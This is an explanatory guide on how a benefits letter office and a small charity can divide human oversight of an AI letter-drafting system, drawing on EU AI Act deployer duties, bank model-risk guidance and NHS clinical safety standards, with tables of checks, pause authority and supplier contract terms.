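| Stopping | Make it possible to override an output and halt the system safely | Suspend use if there is reason to think the system may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities |

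Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. After a serious incident, a deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Like the logging rules, both articles take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles but did not change their wording.

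Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But public authorities and their vendors must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. If the letter office were in the EU and had bought its system in 2026, it could have until 2030. But it would be unwise to count on the extra time, because the system is updated every few weeks and an update could change the design significantly.

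Having caseworkers approve every letter wouldn't exempt the office. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person is involved in its decisions.

The same regulation softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, so a one-hour introduction to AI for the whole office may satisfy the general training duty without satisfying Article 26.

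### Whether deployers must carry out the provider's measures

Suppose the vendor's instructions require a caseworker to check the income in every draft against the original payslip. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't oblige the office to make that check. In their reading, a provider must design the system for oversight and specify oversight measures, but the deployer only has to follow the instructions in a general way, appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears.

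Article 26 doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Its first paragraph requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the human oversight measures. The first paragraph also refers to the third, which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The office can therefore choose which caseworker checks the payslip and when, but the wording implies that somebody will check it.

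The second paragraph adds a duty to choose people with the competence, training, authority and support to do the work. That duty would achieve little if those people could ignore the measures. If the instructions call for a 15-minute check of each file, a caseworker with a target of 40 letters a day doesn't have the necessary support.

Gardhouse and colleagues are right in their weaker claim that the duty to follow instructions doesn't "clearly" extend to complex oversight mechanisms. Article 26 doesn't plainly require deployers to implement every measure. If the instructions merely recommend "appropriate human review", deployers have little specific to implement. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

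The question remains open. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that separate guidance will cover the duties of providers and deployers, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until that guidance is published, a supervisor should treat the provider's measures as binding and ask for instructions specific enough to follow.

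Proving that oversight works is harder than proving that somebody is responsible for it. According to IAPP, companies often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires people to be capable of overriding the system, and that neither a customer nor a regulator can easily verify that they are. They can see that the office appointed and trained someone, but that is poor evidence of what the person would do with a wrong draft. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that contracts will have to settle the matter until the rules apply. However, a record of how many seeded errors caseworkers caught is direct evidence of their ability.

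### How banks check their models

Banks have divided this kind of work for much longer. In 2011 US regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of models, such as formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay. Its central idea, "effective challenge", was that informed people who hadn't built a model should examine it critically and have enough influence to get it changed. One team builds the model, the business uses it, and separate validators check its assumptions, data and results. Senior managers set the rules and settle disputes.

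In the letter office, the business would be the supervisor's team. The team knows the customers and sees the consequences, but relies on validators for the technical checks. The validators can inspect the model and rerun its tests, so they don't have to accept the developers' account.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, a letter aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it still emphasises clear accountability, independent challenge and oversight of vendors. But RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

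The new guidance is also a poor fit for the letter system. My Daily Executive's *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), a blog post, reports that the guidance excludes AI agents, software that follows fixed rules, and generative AI, which includes systems that write text. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) mentions that regulators plan a separate request for information on generative AI and agents, which is consistent with the blog post. A bank could still use the same division of labour for a letter-writing system, but it would have to decide for itself what a validator should test.

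There is little evidence on whether the arrangement prevents losses. Large American banks have all worked under similar guidance, so there is no obvious group to compare them with, and errors that validators catch seldom become public. A well-known failure shows that independent review isn't enough by itself. In January 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk of a portfolio that went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank's own report on the losses, published a year later, found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This halved the result and made the portfolio look safer than it was. A reviewer who worked through one row by hand could have found the mistake.

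### Clinical safety officers in England

The clinical safety officer in England's health service is closer to the non-technical supervisor. Two of the service's standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that use it, each require such an officer. The officer must be a registered clinician trained in risk management, but doesn't need to be a programmer.

The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt a patient, and what the organisation does to prevent it. For a tool that summarises referral letters, one hazard might be that the summary omits an allergy. To control this, a clinician would probably check the allergy list against the original letter, and the officer has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A separate safety case gives the argument and evidence that the software is safe enough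 to use.

The letter office could copy two strengths of this arrangement. Both the vendor and the user have a named person responsible for safety, so each officer has someone to ask. The log also starts from harm to a patient, which a clinician understands, before anyone discusses the technical cause. The office's log might begin with "a claimant misses her appeal deadline" and work back to the software.

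Evidence of the standards' results is no better than it is for banks. The standards apply throughout the English health service, so there is again no obvious comparison group, and a complete hazard log doesn't prove that anybody carries out its controls. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, clinical safety officers monitor AI drift, but the example is an illustration rather than a study of real officers. A clinician with a few days' training in risk management could understand a chart of missed bleeds, but would probably need a statistician to design it and technical staff to supply the data.

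### A table of duties

The letter office has an IT team and a vendor, and can borrow a statistician from another department. Its duties might look like this:

| Check | Who does it | How often | What triggers a handover | Who may stop what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a draft with the file | Caseworker | Every draft | A fact that the file can't settle, or the same error twice: to the supervisor | Caseworker holds that letter |
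| Audit 100 random posted letters | Senior caseworkers who didn't approve them | Monthly | 12 or more wrong letters: to IT and the vendor | Supervisor pauses a type of letter or the whole system |
| Run the 100 cases with known answers | Supervisor's team; IT confirms the version | Monthly and before each update | A case that was right and is now repeatedly wrong: to the vendor | Supervisor refuses the update |
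| Look up 60 posted letters in the log | Supervisor | Monthly | One missing entry: to IT | Supervisor pauses the system if IT can't explain the gap |
| Test that every action leaves a log entry | IT, with results to the supervisor | After each update | Any unrecorded action: to the vendor | IT blocks that action |
| Seed 50 errors | Supervisor chooses them; IT keeps them from the printer | Monthly for three months, then after big changes | A seeded letter reaches the printer: to IT | IT stops all printing |
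| Investigate complaints | Supervisor | As they arrive | A second file with the same error: to IT and the vendor | Supervisor pauses similar letters |
| Compare groups and look for slow drift | Statistician | Every three months | A gap too large for chance: to the supervisor and the legal team | Head of the office limits or ends the system's use |

The handover column lists events that anyone can recognise, because people would argue over what counts as serious if it just said "escalate serious concerns". The supervisor should also send the evidence with each handover. If the supervisor writes "Cases 14 and 61 were right on version 4.4 and wrong in five runs out of five on 4.5", IT knows which cases and versions to check first.

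The monthly checks take about 55 hours, or about 14% of the 400 hours that caseworkers spend on reviews. The audit takes about 25 of those hours and seeding errors takes 20. Reading the test letters and looking up log entries take about ten more, assuming five minutes per letter and two per log entry. A less consequential system, such as one that drafts invitations to staff training, would justify far less time.

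### Who may stop the system

Someone who finds a serious fault late on a Friday shouldn't need a committee's approval to pause the system. In the letter office, the supervisor and the head of IT should each be able to pause it alone. Restarting it should require both to agree, because the supervisor can confirm that the letters are right again and IT can confirm that the cause of the fault is gone.

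This rule will cause some unnecessary pauses. The office sends about 95 letters each working day. Writing a letter by hand takes 40 minutes and reviewing a draft takes 12, so a one-day pause adds about 44 hours of work. The staff who normally review drafts could write only about 28 letters that day, and the rest would be late.

Suppose a fault makes half of all drafts wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors. The office would post about 19 wrong letters that day instead of the usual four. If the letters staff wrote during a pause were about as accurate as usual, the pause would prevent 15 wrong ones. It would save staff time overall if putting each wrong letter right took more than about three hours. If only one alarm in three were real, that threshold would rise to nearly nine hours. Even then, a pause may well be worthwhile for wrong refusals, which can lead to appeals and unpaid rent,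 but it wouldn't be for a misprinted office address.

The power to stop the system also has to work in practice. Gaube and colleagues point out that people need permission, skill and willingness to intervene, as well as an available intervention. The vendor runs the letter system on its own computers, so the office may not be able to switch it off, but the office controls the printer. Twice a year, the supervisor can pause the system without warning, time how long the pause takes to work, and check that no letter already in the queue goes out. A manager who loses a bonus whenever letters are late may be reluctant to stop the system, even with permission.

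### An organisation with no technical staff

A housing charity with nine employees and no IT team has far fewer options. It might use an AI system to draft 150 letters a month to landlords and councils, but have nobody who could test a log. The supervisor can still check letters, keep a set of test cases and investigate complaints. The contract with the system's supplier has to cover the work that technical staff would otherwise do.

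| Missing technical duty | What the contract should require | How the charity can check |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling updates | Two weeks' notice, with the old version available in the meantime | Run its test cases on both versions |
| Retrieving logs | A readable log for any letter within two working days | Ask for one every month |
| Investigating faults | Written answers to specific questions, and a list of known faults | Ask about a fault it has already confirmed |
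| Testing the log and the system's access | Access for an auditor whom the charity chooses | Read the results, including any tests the vendor refused |
| Stopping the system | A pause that the charity controls, with no penalty for using it | Use it twice a year |

The auditor should work for the charity, since an auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to keep the vendor happy. If four days' work costs £3,200 a year, that comes to about £1.78 a letter. Ten charities with the same product could share the audit for £320 each, although a shared audit wouldn't cover their individual settings. An annual audit covers only the versions the auditor tests, so the charity still has to run its own cases after every update.

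A promise of compensation can give the vendor a reason to take care, but only if it is large enough. In Bauer's model, the payment has to be at least

loss / chance of proving the failure

If a bad letter costs the charity £1,000 and the charity can prove only half of such failures, the vendor would have to pay £2,000 for each one proved. Courts may not enforce that much, because under English law a payment must not be out of all proportion to a legitimate interest that the contract protects. Bauer suggests that keeping people able to take over from the AI might be such an interest, but knows of no court that has accepted this. The charity would also recover nothing if the vendor had no money.

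Many vendors won't negotiate with a customer this small. The charity can then limit the system to letters that a person can check completely, such as appointment reminders with three facts in them, or do without it. It should also be careful about branding because, according to Data Protection Report, an organisation that puts its own name and trademark on someone else's high-risk system can become its provider under the EU AI Act. A charity in the EU that did this could take on design duties it has no means of meeting.

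### When each side relies on the other

When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other. In the letter office, IT's screen might show green lights because the system is running and responding quickly. The supervisor might take them to mean that the letters are right, while IT assumes that caseworkers would mention any wrong ones.

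Adding a second checker can reduce the share of errors caught. If one careful caseworker catches 60% of errors, two who work independently and just as carefully would catch 84% between them (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 35%, together they would catch about 58%.

The remedy is to assign each check to one named person, who shows the latest dated result at a short monthly meeting. The result has to be specific, such as "The log test on 3 June found two emails with no entry" rather than "no problems with the log". A half-hour meeting of five people takes two and a half staff hours a month, and the office also has to train deputies to cover holidays and illness. Some people may stop looking at anything outside their own checks, so the meeting should include time for observations that no one's checks cover.

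### Blame without control

M. C. Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, but this person protects the technology's reputation. Horizon's postmasters were in this position because they had to answer for losses in accounts that only Fujitsu could fully examine. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight expose junior staff to the same treatment.

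A supervisor can check for this problem before accepting the job by asking, for every duty, whether they can see the relevant evidence, change what happens, and stop the system. If the job description makes them responsible for a complete log but IT never shares its test results, they should get the results or hand the duty to IT. The supervisor should apply the same test to the caseworkers. It would be unfair to discipline someone for missing an error in a file she had no time to open because of her daily target.

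Matching supervisors' duties to their powers has drawbacks. A senior manager has to accept responsibility for whatever the supervisor can't control, the vendor may charge more for access, and a supervisor with the authority to stop the system will sometimes halt work that was fine. Supervisors also remain accountable for how they use their powers. Someone who saw 12 wrong letters in an audit and could have paused the system but did nothing should have to explain why.

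### Technical staff who check their own work

The programmer who connected the letter system to the case files may be the worst person to test the connection, even though she is the obvious choice, because her tests may repeat her own assumptions. If she thought that every payslip arrived as a scan, she probably won't test a photograph of one. This can happen without dishonesty, though a vendor that tests its own repair also has a commercial reason to declare success.

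Banks deal with this by employing separate validators. A cheaper option for the letter office is for the supervisor to choose the test cases and keep them hidden until the day IT runs them. This is good at exposing wrong assumptions about claimants, but won't reveal a weakness such as a password stored where anyone can read it. The office needs a technician who didn't build the connection to look for those weaknesses, perhaps from a neighbouring council in exchange for similar help. Two days of testing after each major update would also take about a day of the programmer's time to explain the system, and would delay the update.

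Supervisors' work needs independent checks too. The 2011 banking guidance warned that people who use a model may challenge it only weakly if changing it would hurt their own part of the business. A supervisor who promised that the letter system would save £100,000 a year has a similar reason to count a doubtful letter as correct. Once a year, someone from outside the team could recheck 30 of the audited letters without seeing the original verdicts. This would take seven and a half hours at 15 minutes a file.
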